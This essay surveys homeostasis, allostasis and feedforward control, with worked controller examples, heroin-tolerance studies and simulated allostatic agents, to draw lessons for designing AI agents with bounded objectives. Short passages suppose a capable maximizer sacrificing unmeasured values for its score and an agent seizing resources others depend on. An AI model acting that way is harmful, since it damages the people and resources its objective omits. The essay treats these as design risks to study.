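# Lessons from allostasis for designing agents that regulate many objectives without maximizing any

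## Homeostasis, allostasis and maximization

Allostasis is an account of how the body regulates itself, in which the brain predicts what the body is about to need and changes internal conditions, such as blood pressure or blood sugar, to meet that need. Sterling and Eyer (1988) introduced the word in *Allostasis* as a challenge to homeostasis, the older and much better known account. In homeostasis, the body keeps vital internal variables within a range that supports life, classically by correcting deviations after they occur.

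Homeostasis and allostasis are ideas from physiology, but they also bear on the design of artificial agents, which are computer systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. The standard theory describes such agents as maximizing a single score. A living body has many needs at once, and for most of them too much is as harmful as too little. Physiology is therefore an obvious source of ideas for designers who want an agent to look after several things without pushing any of them to an extreme, though the physiology is more disputed than they might expect.

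### Bernard, Cannon and the internal environment

The French physiologist Claude Bernard (1813–1878) observed that the tissues of a higher animal live in the body's own fluids (blood plasma, lymph and the liquid between the cells) rather than in the outside world. He called these fluids the *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment, and wrote in his last book that their fixity is the condition of free and independent life. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) explains that this much-quoted sentence comes from a comparison of three forms of life. In seeds, life is latent. In plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates, activity rises and falls with the surroundings. Birds and mammals stay active in both heat and cold because they keep four things steady in the blood: water, heat, oxygen and reserves of energy. Bernard wrote of "relative constancy" for water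 and a "more or less constant" quantity of oxygen, so he seems to have meant a tolerable range rather than an exact value. *Homeostasis* (Billman, 2020) adds that, for Bernard, stability comes first and makes independent life possible.

The American physiologist Walter Cannon (1871–1945) coined the word homeostasis in 1926, defined it at length in a 1929 paper and popularized it in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932). He formed it from the Greek for "similar" rather than the Greek for "same", and warned in the book that it does not imply "something set and immobile, a stagnation".

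Cannon's main illustration was blood sugar. He treated anything between 70 and 130 milligrams per deciliter as ordinary variation. Above 130, some of the sugar seeps into the loose connective tissue under the skin and around the muscles, and the liver and muscles convert some of it to glycogen, a storage form. Above 180, sugar overflows into the kidney. Below 70, the body turns glycogen back into sugar. Serious symptoms appear only at about 45, and Cannon called the band from 45 to 70 the margin of safety. As Bechtel and Bich point out, nothing has to measure the sugar and compare it with a stored ideal. For example, the seepage into loose tissue reverses on its own when the concentration in the blood drops.

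Cannon also meant homeostasis as a guide to research. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* (Lee, 2019) lists the six postulates of Cannon's 1929 paper, and a physiologist can use most of them to decide what to look for. If an internal state holds steady, something is resisting change, and often several factors do so together or in turn. If a known factor pushes the state one way, it is reasonable to search for another that pushes it back.

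### The feedback loop

The version of homeostasis that most students learn comes as much from engineering as from Cannon. James Watt's governor had kept steam engines at a steady speed since the eighteenth century, and in 1868 James Clerk Maxwell worked out the mathematics of such devices. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that all purposeful behavior requires negative feedback, in which a system corrects its deviations from a goal. Wiener named the resulting field cybernetics. According to *Homeostasis and Health* (Bich and Menatti, 2025), its practitioners wanted a minimal abstract mechanism that would describe control in both organisms and machines. From the mid-1960s biomedical engineers applied this analysis to the body, and the textbook author Arthur Guyton brought it into medical teaching.

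*A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) uses a car's cruise control to explain the parts of the loop. Speed is the regulated variable, the quantity that the system keeps within limits. A sensor measures the speed, and the system compares it with the set point, a reference value chosen by the driver. The difference is the error. A controller turns the error into a command, and an effector, here the throttle, acts on the speed. When a hill slows the car, the error grows, the throttle opens and the car recovers. Responding to a measured deviation in this way is called feedback control. In the body, core temperature is a regulated variable, and shivering and sweating are among its effectors.

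Modell and colleagues distinguish regulated variables from quantities that the body only adjusts. Blood pressure has sensors in the arteries. Heart rate has none, and the nervous system raises and lowers it freely to regulate blood pressure. Keeping blood pressure steady can therefore depend on large changes in heart rate.

The last part of the loop is the gain, which sets how strongly the system responds to an error of a given size. The physiologist H. T. Hammel wrote it into an equation for body temperature in 1965. With S for the set point, it reads:

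R − R₀ = α(T − S)

Here R is the metabolic rate, R₀ is its basal level, T is the measured temperature and the multiplier α is the gain. For heat production, α has to be negative so that a temperature below the set point raises the metabolic rate. The extra heat then changes T, which closes the loop.

Suppose that a cold room would cool the body by 5 degrees if the body did nothing, and that the body's response warms it by 9 degrees for each degree of error, a gain of 9. The temperature settles half a degree below the set point, where the response provides 4.5 degrees of warming and offsets all but 0.5 of the 5 degrees of cooling. In general, the remaining error equals the disturbance divided by one plus the gain around the whole loop. A proportional loop like this one never removes the error entirely, because its response shrinks with the error and would be zero if the error were. A higher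 gain leaves a smaller error, but when the response is delayed, a high gain makes the variable overshoot and oscillate, which engineers call ringing.

By the later twentieth century, textbooks commonly equated homeostasis with this loop, and Guyton's described homeostasis as the maintenance of static, or constant, conditions. Modell and colleagues use "set point" more carefully, to mean a normal range that can move, and they admit that for most variables nobody knows which cells would generate a set-point signal. Some physiologists who study body temperature have concluded that no central set point exists.

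### Sterling and Eyer's proposal

Peter Sterling came to allostasis through politics. In his chapter for Schulkin (2004), *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation*, he recalls canvassing door to door in poor Black neighborhoods of Cleveland in the mid-1960s and meeting many people partly paralyzed by strokes. Joseph Eyer had gathered evidence that stroke, heart disease and high blood pressure accompany migration, unemployment, divorce and other social disruption. Microscopists were finding nerve fibers on all blood vessels and most hormone-secreting cells. These fibers give the brain a direct route to the organs that set blood pressure. If social life could raise blood pressure by that route, a high reading did not necessarily mean that part of the body was broken.

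Sterling and Eyer coined "allostasis" to convey "stability through change". An organism stays stable by varying all of its internal parameters to match what the environment demands. This makes feedforward control central, because the organism acts on a predicted disturbance before measuring any deviation. Local feedback loops remain, but in Sterling's diagram a prediction drawn from prior knowledge feeds into the loop and overrides it.

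By 2004 Sterling had arranged the theory under six principles:

1. Organisms are efficient. Natural selection fits the capacity of each organ to the loads it will most likely meet, plus a modest safety margin, because spare capacity costs fuel and a shortfall can kill.
2. Efficiency requires trade-offs. Organs share blood and fuel, which spares each of them a large reserve of its own.
3. Efficiency requires prediction. The pancreas, for instance, releases insulin at the sight and smell of a meal.
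4. Sensors adapt to the inputs they are likely to receive. Light intensity changes ten-billion-fold between day and night, while a visual sensor responds in proportion over only a tenfold range, so the sensor has to keep shifting that range.
5. Effectors adapt their output to the range of demand they are likely to face.
6. Predictive regulation depends on behavior, and the neural mechanisms behind the behavior adapt as well. Sterling's example in *Allostasis* (2012) is an animal that saves energy by moving to a warmer place before it cools.

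Almost everything in the list follows from the premise of efficiency. A feedback loop responds only after an error has occurred and then uses resources to correct it, which is why Sterling calls feedback inherently inefficient and doubts that it could be the main mechanism. The premise has some independent support. Physiologists have found that the capacities of the gut, lungs, circulation and muscles roughly match one another, as they should if natural selection removes excess capacity. But a general argument that prediction would be more efficient does not establish that the body controls any particular variable by prediction, so Sterling also needed measurements.

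### Twenty-four hours of blood pressure

His main example is a record, published by Bevan and colleagues in 1969, of one healthy adult's arterial pressure, plotted every five minutes for a day and a night. Doctors write blood pressure as two numbers in millimeters of mercury, the peak as the heart contracts and the low point between beats. For two hours the subject's pressure stayed around 110/70. It fell to 80/50 as he dozed in a lecture, jumped to 150/70 when somebody jabbed him with a pin, and returned to 80/50 once he recognized the prank. During sexual intercourse it reached 170/90. In sleep it dropped to about 70/40, with one hour as low as 55/30. In the morning it rose nearly to its level during sex and stayed high for hours.

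Sterling argues that the swings in blood pressure are the product of precise control, whereas the simplest homeostatic reading treats them as errors around a set point of 110/70. If the body were defending 110/70, the pressure should stay near that level except when something arousing drove it up, but it spent about as much time far below the level as above it. A controller with too much or too little gain would also produce recognizable faults, such as ringing or lag, and Sterling finds neither in the record. The changes last for seconds, minutes or hours, and each fits what the subject was doing at the time. He concludes that the brain estimates how much blood flow the next stretch of activity will require and sets the pressure accordingly. It sends the same message to the heart, the blood vessels and the kidneys at once, with hormones in support, so that together they overpower the reflexes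 that would resist the change. On this account, 110/70 is the value that meets the most frequent demand.

The argument against a single fixed value is strong, and later work supports it with many more people. Lee cites studies in which people with normal, borderline and high blood pressure all had higher readings at work than at home or asleep. The argument that this variation reflects prediction is weaker. Sterling shows no separate measure of demand, only notes on what the subject was doing, and some of the episodes look like reactions, such as the spike that followed the pin. A feedback loop whose set point moved with the subject's state could also produce much of the same trace. Sterling gives this alternative, which the biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky had named rheostasis, only a few lines. Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological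 Regulation*, suggest why such records cannot settle the question. The difference between the two theories may lie in the several loops that act on the regulated variable, so they advise researchers to look past its value and study those loops.

### Whether allostasis is a new idea

Defenders of homeostasis reply that Sterling attacked a theory its founders never held. Ramsay and Woods reread the original texts and found that neither Bernard nor Cannon thought the body holds a variable at one fixed level. The idea of a fixed set point arrived later, with control engineering. The defenders are right about this, as the wide range Cannon allowed for blood sugar shows.

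Ramsay and Woods find neither learning nor anticipation in Cannon's descriptions of homeostasis, which is a little odd, because he knew of examples of anticipation. Sterling cites Cannon's 1920 report that the blood sugar of Harvard football players waiting for a game rose so high that it spilled into their urine. Ramsay and Woods note that Cannon also knew of digestive secretions that the brain triggers without any food in the stomach. They would broaden the definition of homeostasis to fit the evidence, since an anticipatory response defends the same variables and only starts sooner.

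The physiologist Roger Carpenter, whose 2004 article Ramsay and Woods summarize, is blunter and regards allostasis as a vague cluster of ideas that had always belonged to homeostasis. He blames teachers for presenting negative feedback as the only kind of biological control. Day's 2005 paper, *Defining stress as a prelude to mapping its neurocircuitry*, is subtitled "no help from allostasis". Other researchers had tied allostasis to allostatic load, the wear that accumulates in the body from repeated or prolonged regulatory effort. Ramsay and Woods report that Day asked whether homeostasis doesn't already imply such wear, which one could just as well call homeostatic load.

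The chronology also favors the critics. Hans Selye had described the resetting of set points under stress in 1973, and the circadian biologist Martin Moore-Ede had distinguished "predictive" from "reactive" homeostasis in 1986, two years before Sterling and Eyer published. Sterling can still claim as his own the view that regulation relies mostly on prediction, with feedback assisting. This claim is about physiology rather than terminology, and it gets unexpected support from Ramsay and Woods (2016), who hold in *Physiological Regulation* that the bulk of the evidence shows most regulation occurring without negative feedback. They disagree with Sterling about the brain's role because they see no basis for a central controller that steers the responses toward a chosen set point.

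There are still three competing proposals for how to use the two terms. Sterling wants allostasis to replace homeostasis. Michael Power and Jay Schulkin regard the two as compatible and complementary parts of regulation and would keep both. Bechtel and Bich would restore a broad sense of homeostasis that includes allostasis. They define it by its purpose, which is to keep the organism in a state in which it can carry on its activities, by whatever means. This definition is faithful to Cannon, but because it covers every means of staying alive, calling a process homeostatic no longer indicates which means the body is using.

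Ramsay and Woods describe a common habit of reserving "homeostasis" for normal regulation and "allostasis" for regulation that has become dysfunctional or a strain on the body, which nearly reverses what Sterling and Eyer meant. The argument continues in medical teaching, where Kamel-ElSayed, Waly and Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Bridging physiology and psychology*, redefine homeostasis to include anticipation and present this as an extension of the classical idea. They concede that the balance between prediction and reflex differs from one variable to another. Local chemistry and reflexes hold blood acidity within a very narrow range, while learning and circumstance have more influence on stress hormones and inflammation. For anyone copying the body's methods, this difference between variables is more useful than settling the terminology, because it suggests matching the type of control to how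 narrow the safe range is.

### Maximizers and bounded objectives

The goal of regulation, whether by feedback or by prediction, is to have enough of something, while much of the theory of artificial agents starts from the goal of getting the most. A maximizer is an agent that chooses the available action with the highest expected value of a single score. The expected value is the average score across the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

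Suppose an automatic feeder on a home fish tank is scored by how many grams of food it delivers each day. One setting always delivers 2 grams. Another, faulty setting delivers 5 grams on half of the days and nothing on the rest. A maximizer picks the faulty setting because its expected value is higher, at 2.5 grams. If somebody adds a setting that delivers 10 grams, the maximizer switches to it, because no amount of food counts as enough.

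A bounded objective has a target or a range, and too much is as bad as too little. Suppose the fish need between 1 and 2 grams a day, and the penalty is zero inside that range and otherwise equals the distance to the nearest limit. The reliable setting now has a penalty of zero. The faulty one misses the range every day, by 3 grams when it overfeeds and by 1 gram when it delivers nothing, so its expected penalty is 2. The agent now prefers the reliable setting instead of the faulty one, although neither setting has changed.

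Besides food, the tank needs water that stays near 25 degrees and carries enough oxygen. These needs interfere with one another because warm water holds less oxygen than cool water, and leftover food uses up oxygen as it rots. An agent in charge of the whole tank has several bounded objectives, and it needs an aggregation rule to turn them into one choice. It might add up the penalties, or it might deal first with whichever need is furthest out of range, and the two rules can lead to different decisions under the same conditions.

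These definitions can overlap. An agent that always picks the action with the smallest expected total penalty is still a maximizer, because it maximizes the negative of that penalty. The bounds remove the advantage of delivering ever more food, but they don't change how the agent chooses.

Machine builders have borrowed ideas from regulation since the days of cybernetics. Designers of AI agents are returning to it now because of a weakness in single scores. A designer can rarely write down everything that matters, and a capable maximizer will sacrifice any amount of what the score omits for a small gain in what it measures. A fish feeder that does this can harm only its tank, but an agent that can spend money or run programs on other people's computers can do much more damage. Bounded objectives may help, since an agent already within its range gains nothing by pressing on, and the body already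 keeps dozens of variables in bounds at once. But Sterling, for one, treats the body's regulation as a form of optimizing. In Schulkin's volume, he says the goal of all the body's fluctuations is the best performance with the least expenditure.

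## Acting before an error appears

Feedback control has to wait for an error, but feedforward control can act before one appears. How much a body or a machine gains from acting early depends largely on how old its measurements are and how strongly it can safely react to them.

### A reserve with a steady drain

Let x be a reserve that a controller tries to hold at a target s, such as the charge in a robot's battery. At every step a constant drain removes d units and the controller adds u units:

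x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) − d

The controller works from a reading that is one step old, and it responds in proportion to the shortfall in that reading, with gain K:

u(t) = K(s − x(t−1))

When x stops changing, the controller is adding exactly what the drain removes, so K(s − x) = d and x settles d/K below the target. With K = 0.5 and d = 4, the gap is 8, because the controller adds 4 units only when the shortfall is 8. If the target is 100 and the reserve starts full, it drops to 90 within three steps, then recovers and settles at 92.

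A higher gain would shrink the gap, but the old reading limits how high the gain can go. If e is the distance between x and its resting value, then e(t+1) = e(t) − K·e(t−1), and the solutions are built from powers of the roots of z² − z + K = 0. Disturbances die away only if both roots have magnitude below 1, which requires K to be between 0 and 1. Between K = 0.25 and K = 1, the reserve oscillates as it settles. At K = 1 it oscillates forever with a period of six steps, and above that the swings grow. The gap d/K therefore exceeds d at any stable gain, so a drain of 4 leaves the reserve more than 4 units short. With an up-to-date reading, the gain could go almost to 2, which would shrink the gap to just over 2 units.

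Now give the controller a forecast f of the drain, and let it add that amount without waiting for a shortfall:

u(t) = f + K(s − x(t−1))

The gap becomes (d − f)/K. A fixed forecast doesn't depend on x, so it leaves the limits on K unchanged and carries no risk of oscillation of its own. With K = 0.5, the reserve settles as follows:

| Actual drain | Forecast | Resting place of x |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 below target |
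| 4 | 3 | 2 below target |
| 4 | 4 | on target |
| 4 | 8 | 8 above target |
| 0 | 4 | 8 above target |

A fairly poor forecast can still help. Against a drain of 4, any forecast between 0 and 8 leaves a smaller gap than no forecast. The dangerous case is the last row, where there is no drain. Plain feedback would have left the reserve on target, so the forecast causes the whole error of 8.

Prediction can handle most of the regulation, but without feedback even small forecast errors accumulate. If K is zero, the reserve changes by f − d at every step, so with a forecast of 3 and a drain of 4, it loses one unit per step until it is empty.

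The controller needs a forecast only when the safe range is narrow. If the reserve can stray 12 units from its target without harm, feedback with a gain of 0.5 is enough to handle the drain. If it can stray only 3 units, no gain is high enough, and the controller has to predict the drain.

### Early signals in the body

The simplest way to act early is to sense the cause of a disturbance instead of its effect. When somebody walks into a cold room, their skin cools first. Ramsay and Woods describe how temperature sensors in the skin trigger reflexes that narrow blood vessels near the surface and raise heat production before core temperature changes. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a cow with a sensitive thermometer in its brain. When ice-cold air blows past the animal, the brain gets warmer without cooling first. A center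 in the brain also responds to cold blood, but they describe it as only a reserve. They cite no measurements for this example.

These reflexes require no learning. They work because cold skin has usually meant that the core is about to cool, and evolution has built that pattern into the nervous system.

Meals are a more complicated case, because eating maintains the body's store of fat but disturbs other variables by raising blood sugar, body temperature and the concentration of the blood. Woods named this conflict the eating paradox in 1991. The body reduces the disturbance with early "cephalic" responses, which begin in the head, such as the release of insulin at the sight and taste of food. Insulin moves sugar out of the blood, and according to Ramsay and Woods, its early release blunts the rise in blood sugar after the meal.

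Anticipation may also explain why blood sugar can dip just before eating. Some researchers have read the dip as a shortage that makes the animal eat, which would be ordinary negative feedback. Ramsay and Woods argue that it could instead be an anticipatory response, with the body lowering its sugar ahead of a much larger rise. Their view is supported by evidence that people and animals mostly start meals out of habit, at a certain hour or when food is available, and seldom because they are short of energy. If Ramsay and Woods are right, the body accepts a small error before the meal to reduce the error after it.

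Other anticipatory responses follow the time of day. According to *Biological Prescience* (Deans, 2021), Moore-Ede proposed predictive homeostasis because he had noticed that daily cycles in body temperature, growth hormone, potassium excretion and the stress hormone cortisol start to rise or fall before the changes in light or sleep that supposedly drive them.

Deans also shows that prediction doesn't require a brain. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* spends part of its life in soil. When an animal swallows it, it gets warmer first and runs out of oxygen later, in the intestine. Switching to a metabolism that works without oxygen takes time and resources, and a badly timed switch can kill the cell. In an experiment that Deans reviews, researchers warmed the bacteria while oxygen was plentiful. The cells turned down the genes for using oxygen and turned up those for living without it.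 Warmth usually precedes the loss of oxygen in the bacterium's life, although it doesn't cause it.

A cell that waited for the oxygen to fall would have to copy genes and build proteins before it could respond, and this delay has the same effect as the old reading in the worked example. Deans concludes that anticipation is most useful when responses are slow and the environment is uncertain, as long as an early signal reliably precedes the change. Where conditions shift too fast and erratically to track, some organisms switch between responses at random. Sensing extra signals also takes resources, and acting on a misleading one can harm the organism.

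### Tolerance that depends on the room

Research on drugs provides the clearest evidence of what happens when a learned forecast fails. Heroin suppresses the brain center that controls breathing, which is usually how it kills. Siegel (2016), in *The Heroin Overdose Mystery*, explains that most injections don't kill because the body detects the disturbance and opposes it, so the effects weaken while the drug is still in the blood. He says nobody would survive a first dose without this reaction.

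With repeated use, the body also learns to expect the drug through Pavlovian conditioning, in which a neutral cue that regularly comes before an important event begins to trigger a response of its own. For a regular user, the cues might be a particular room and the people in it. They come to trigger the opposing response before the drug takes effect, so the drug has less effect. Siegel holds that this learned response accounts for part of the tolerance that builds up over weeks and months. If so, a dose that a user can normally survive should be more dangerous where the cues are missing.

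Siegel, Hinson and colleagues (1982), in *Heroin "Overdose" Death*, tested this in rats. They gave each rat 15 heroin injections, one every other day, and raised the dose from 1 to 8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. On the days between, they injected a sugar solution. Some rats always received heroin in the colony where they lived and sugar solution in a separate room with constant white noise. The rest had the reverse, so that differences between the rooms themselves would not bias the results.

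Every rat then received 15 milligrams per kilogram, nearly double its previous maximum. The researchers injected 37 rats in the place where the rats usually got heroin and 42 in the place where they had only received the sugar solution. Florida Tech's *Classically Conditioned Drug Tolerance*, a teaching summary, gives the death rates as 32 percent in the usual place and 64 percent in the other. In each of the experiment's six runs, a larger share died in the place the rats did not associate with heroin.

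The two groups had received the same doses at the same intervals, so drug history cannot explain the difference between them. But rats with no experience of heroin died more often than either group, which means some of the tolerance did not depend on where the rats were injected. Siegel reports that later experiments with rats and mice found the same effect of place for alcohol and the sedative pentobarbital.

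The evidence in people is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Siegel describes a man, K.J., who died in Budapest in 1999 after injecting about as much heroin as he had taken safely the day before. Others had bought from the same dealer and noticed nothing unusual, and the morphine in his blood (the body turns heroin into morphine) was a fraction of what should kill an experienced user. For four years he had injected at home with his wife. That day, having promised her he would stop, he injected alone in a public toilet. Researchers in Newark and Barcelona interviewed people who had survived overdoses and found that most had taken the drug somewhere new to them.

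Siegel accepts that some users die because they take too much or combine heroin with alcohol or other sedatives. But in Detroit in the 1970s, about three quarters of those who died of an overdose had no more morphine in their blood than heroin users who had died by homicide. Loss of tolerance after a period without the drug doesn't seem to be the general explanation either, because a study of dead users' hair, which preserves a record of past drug use, found no sign that abstinence was critical. The interviews and case reports depend on people's memories, and nobody could ethically run the decisive experiment on humans, so the argument depends mostly on animal experiments.

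In the terms of the worked example, the drug is the drain and the forecast comes from familiar surroundings. In a strange place the forecast drops toward zero, and feedback must correct nearly the whole disturbance. Tolerance has meanwhile let the user move up to doses that feedback alone might never have been able to counter. The surroundings can also cause the opposite mistake by triggering the opposing response when no drug follows. Siegel has applied the same analysis to withdrawal.

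The analogy suggests that an artificial agent that has learned its forecasts in one setting may take on loads there that it cannot handle anywhere else. This hypothesis needs testing, since findings in rats don't guarantee that it holds for artificial agents.

### Whether a regulator must contain a model

A regulator needs some basis for its forecasts. Two well-known results about what a regulator must contain to regulate well have similar slogans but prove different things.

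The standard source for the internal model principle in control theory is a 1976 paper by Francis and Wonham. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states it, under suitable hypotheses a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them. For a constant drain, the generator is the rule that the next value equals the present one, and the matching copy is a running total. Suppose the controller in the worked example has no forecast, but keeps a total that grows at each step by 5 percent of the measured shortfall, and adds this total to its output. The total stops changing only when the shortfall is zero. By then it equals the drain, so the gap of 8 disappears. Engineers call this integral control. To cancel a disturbance that rose and fell every day, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same period.

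Integral control is feedback that also predicts, because the running total is in effect a forecast of the drain, built up from past errors. That forecast can be wrong. If the drain of 4 suddenly stops, the total is still 4, and the reserve climbs to 10 above the target before the total runs down.

This qualifies a claim by Conant and Ashby, who call error-driven regulation "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method" because it must always leave some variation in the outcome. They are right about disturbances that stay unpredictable, but a constant drain is predictable after the first few steps. The internal model principle needs further conditions for nonlinear systems, and the resulting controller may work only within a limited region. The principle also concerns perfect cancellation, which an agent that only has to stay within a range often doesn't need.

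Conant and Ashby's own result, the good regulator theorem, sounds more sweeping. They consider a system in some state S and a regulator that takes an action R. Together these determine an outcome Z. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

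The proof starts with a regulator that, in one particular state, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could shift some probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall. That would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and lower its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore get a single outcome from each state. If several actions produce that outcome, it can drop all but one of them without changing the result. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model.

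The theorem shows that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a function of the system's state. The paper's title overstates this result. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the usual criticism that the proof assumes the regulator knows the state perfectly, so it never has to infer it, and that the definition of a model is so loose that a device that copied its input to its output would qualify. Measuring regulation by entropy causes a further problem. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* illustrates it with a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as a good regulator because the outcome hardly varies. This is a serious defect for bounded objectives, since holding a variable steady at the wrong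 value is a failure.

In the discussion of that article, Richard Kennaway objects that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats. An ordinary thermostat senses the room temperature, which is the outcome, but not the weather that disturbs it. Other participants reply that one can split the loop into time steps and apply the theorem to each. Kennaway rejects this and points to a commercial precision controller that senses only the temperature and whose manual gives no sign of a model. The exchange doesn't refute the theorem, since nobody claims that such controllers are optimal, but it weakens the advice Conant and Ashby drew from it, that a designer should always begin by building a model.

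Later authors have tried to prove something closer to the title. Wentworth gives four conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. It must make optimal decisions. Its information must arrive in at least two installments, so that it has to remember the first. Its memory must be scarce enough that it stores as little as possible. And the later information must be able to determine which of a wide variety of tasks it has to do. An aquarium keeper would be in this position if she inspected a tank in the morning, could write only a short note, and learned in the afternoon which of many jobs to do. Her note would have to cover everything that could matter for any of the jobs and nothing else. Wentworth proves that, under these conditions, what the regulator stores is equivalent to the probabilities of all the system's possible states, given what it has observed.

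Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replace entropy with a "good set" of acceptable states, such as every state in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent regulates if there is a collection of joint states of agent and environment, all inside the good set, that the two never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can then list the environmental states that go with it in this collection and treat the list as what the agent "believes". They prove that these beliefs always update consistently as new sensory input arrives. Every good regulator therefore has a model, in the sense that an observer can consistently describe it as having one.

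This version needs few assumptions, and its good set is effectively a bounded objective, but the model can be trivial. A doorstop counts as a regulator because it keeps a door open, and under the theorem its model is a single unchanging belief that the door is somewhere in the acceptable set. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs have to change with each clue. Most animals and machines fall somewhere between the two. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model can be trivial, and they don't advise designers to start with one.

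Neuroscientists have proposed models for other reasons. *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) argues that the brain can meet the body's needs in advance only if it models the changing sensory conditions inside the body. That is plausible, but the theorems cannot confirm it, because they apply equally to doorstops and so give no evidence about what researchers will find in a brain.

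### Two simulated agents

Researchers have also built small artificial agents that must meet their own needs. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (Khan and Lowe, 2024) describes a simulated agent based on active inference, a theory in which an agent has preferred sensations and picks the actions it expects to bring them about. The agent has two internal variables, energy and "socialness", which range from 0 to 1. Each drops by 0.03 per step and has an initial target of 0.7. Food and a friend each have a 20 percent chance of appearing at each step. The agent can eat, play or explore. Eating restores 0.4 energy if food is present, playing restores 0.4 socialness if the friend is present, and exploring guarantees that both will be present at the next step. The agent dies if its energy reaches zero.

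Khan and Lowe added a signal modeled on the stress hormone cortisol. It rises when the agent's observations become more surprising and when no action looks clearly better than the others. The signal moves the energy target and, in one version, changes how fast the agent learns. They ran four versions ten times each for 300 steps. The basic agent stayed alive for 41 percent of the time on average. A version that could learn how its situation changes reached 68 percent. The version with the stress signal and a movable target but no learning reached 89 percent, and the version with both the signal and learning reached 96 percent.

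The gain is large, but its cause is uncertain. All four versions choose actions by their expected results, so the comparison does not test prediction against plain feedback. In the version with 89 percent survival, the energy target rose from 0.7 to an average of 0.81, and a larger reserve would help any agent whose food arrives at random. Testing an agent with a fixed target of 0.81 would have separated the effect of the stress signal from that of the reserve, but Khan and Lowe did not do this. The formula in their preprint also lowers the target when cortisol rises, while their discussion describes the reverse. The agent that lived longest regulated its socialness poorly, and the simulation has no penalty for prolonged stress, as they acknowledge.

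Hayes (2026), in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, asked whether agents that must manage their energy come to carry information about their own future. The agents forage for at most 40 steps on a 7-by-7 grid with three resources and three threats. They receive noisy directions to the nearest resource and threat, a reading of their own energy, and a signal when they are standing on a resource. Some agents use a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step. Others use a spiking network, whose units build up charge and fire somewhat as nerve cells do. An agent succeeds if it collects all the resources with few wasted attempts and fewer than three collisions with threats.

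Hayes recorded the networks' internal activity early in each episode and trained a simple classifier to predict from it whether the agent would succeed. The classifier was scored by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.802 on the main spiking agent, against 0.498 when Hayes shuffled the labels. It scored 0.715 on the recurrent agent, although that agent foraged better overall.

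Early activity therefore carries information about later success, but much of that information was also available from the agents' raw observations. Averaged across agents, internal activity scored 0.760 and raw observations 0.757. Predictions of particular events within the next five steps were much weaker, at 0.648 for successfully consuming a resource and 0.577 for hitting a threat. Hayes interprets the activity as a broad sense of how things are going rather than a forecast of specific upcoming events, which seems fair.

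The parts of the network inspired by allostasis also mattered little. Switching off the energy-sensitive modulation in the trained agents lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points on average. Removing the spiking units' ability to hold charge from one step to the next, which gives the agents memory, lowered it by about 45 points. Hayes built the energy variable and the modulation into the design, so the experiment cannot show that such mechanisms arise by themselves.

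Neither simulation is evidence about safety. In both, the agent succeeds by meeting its own needs or finishing its own task, in a world with nobody it could harm and nobody who might want to stop it. An agent that foresees an energy shortage might prepare modestly or take resources that others depend on, and neither experiment could show which it would do. Both also omit the test that the heroin research suggests, which is to train an agent where a cue reliably predicts a need and then break the connection.

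### Leaving room for a false forecast

The worked example suggests how a designer might guard against a broken connection. In this case, the reserve must stay within 5 units of its target, the gain is 0.5, and a warning signal is sometimes followed by a drain of 4 and sometimes by nothing. If the controller ignores the warning and the drain comes, the reserve falls to 10 units below its target before settling at 8 below. If the controller adds 4 units to offset the expected drain and the drain doesn't come, the reserve rises to 10 above before settling at 8 above. If it adds only 2 units, the reserve stays within 5 units of the target and settles 4 away from it, whether or not the drain comes.

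The half-sized forecast is always somewhat wrong, but never by more than feedback can correct. This follows from the arithmetic, and no physiologist has shown that the body hedges this way. Keeping the error within that limit depends on knowing the largest likely disturbance and keeping the feedback loop working. Prediction reduces error while the forecast is roughly right, but a false forecast causes error that only feedback can correct.

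## Targets that move and loops without a central target

The controllers in the worked examples so far had fixed targets, but the levels that a living body maintains change, some within hours and some over a season. One explanation is that the body compares each variable with a reference value and can shift that value. Many physiologists who study temperature now doubt that any such value exists. They describe several separate loops that act on the variable at once, so its level changes whenever the balance among them changes. The disagreement matters for artificial agents because somebody can read and change a stored target, but an agent made of separate loops may not contain one.

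### Fever and other shifted set points

A person coming down with a fever shivers and reaches for a blanket despite being warmer than usual. The shivering makes sense if the infection has raised the set point to, say, 39 °C, because a body at 38 °C is then a degree too cold. If the set point were fixed at 37 °C, the same body should sweat. In Hammel's equation, the infection has changed S, the set point.

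Mrosovsky calls a change in the level that an animal defends rheostasis, as when some species put on fat before they migrate or hibernate. Ramsay and Woods add that time of day, age, hormones, nutrition and stress can all shift a defended level. They point out that Hammel and others had put an adjustable set point into their models 25 years before Sterling and Eyer published, so a moving target cannot by itself distinguish allostasis from older theories.

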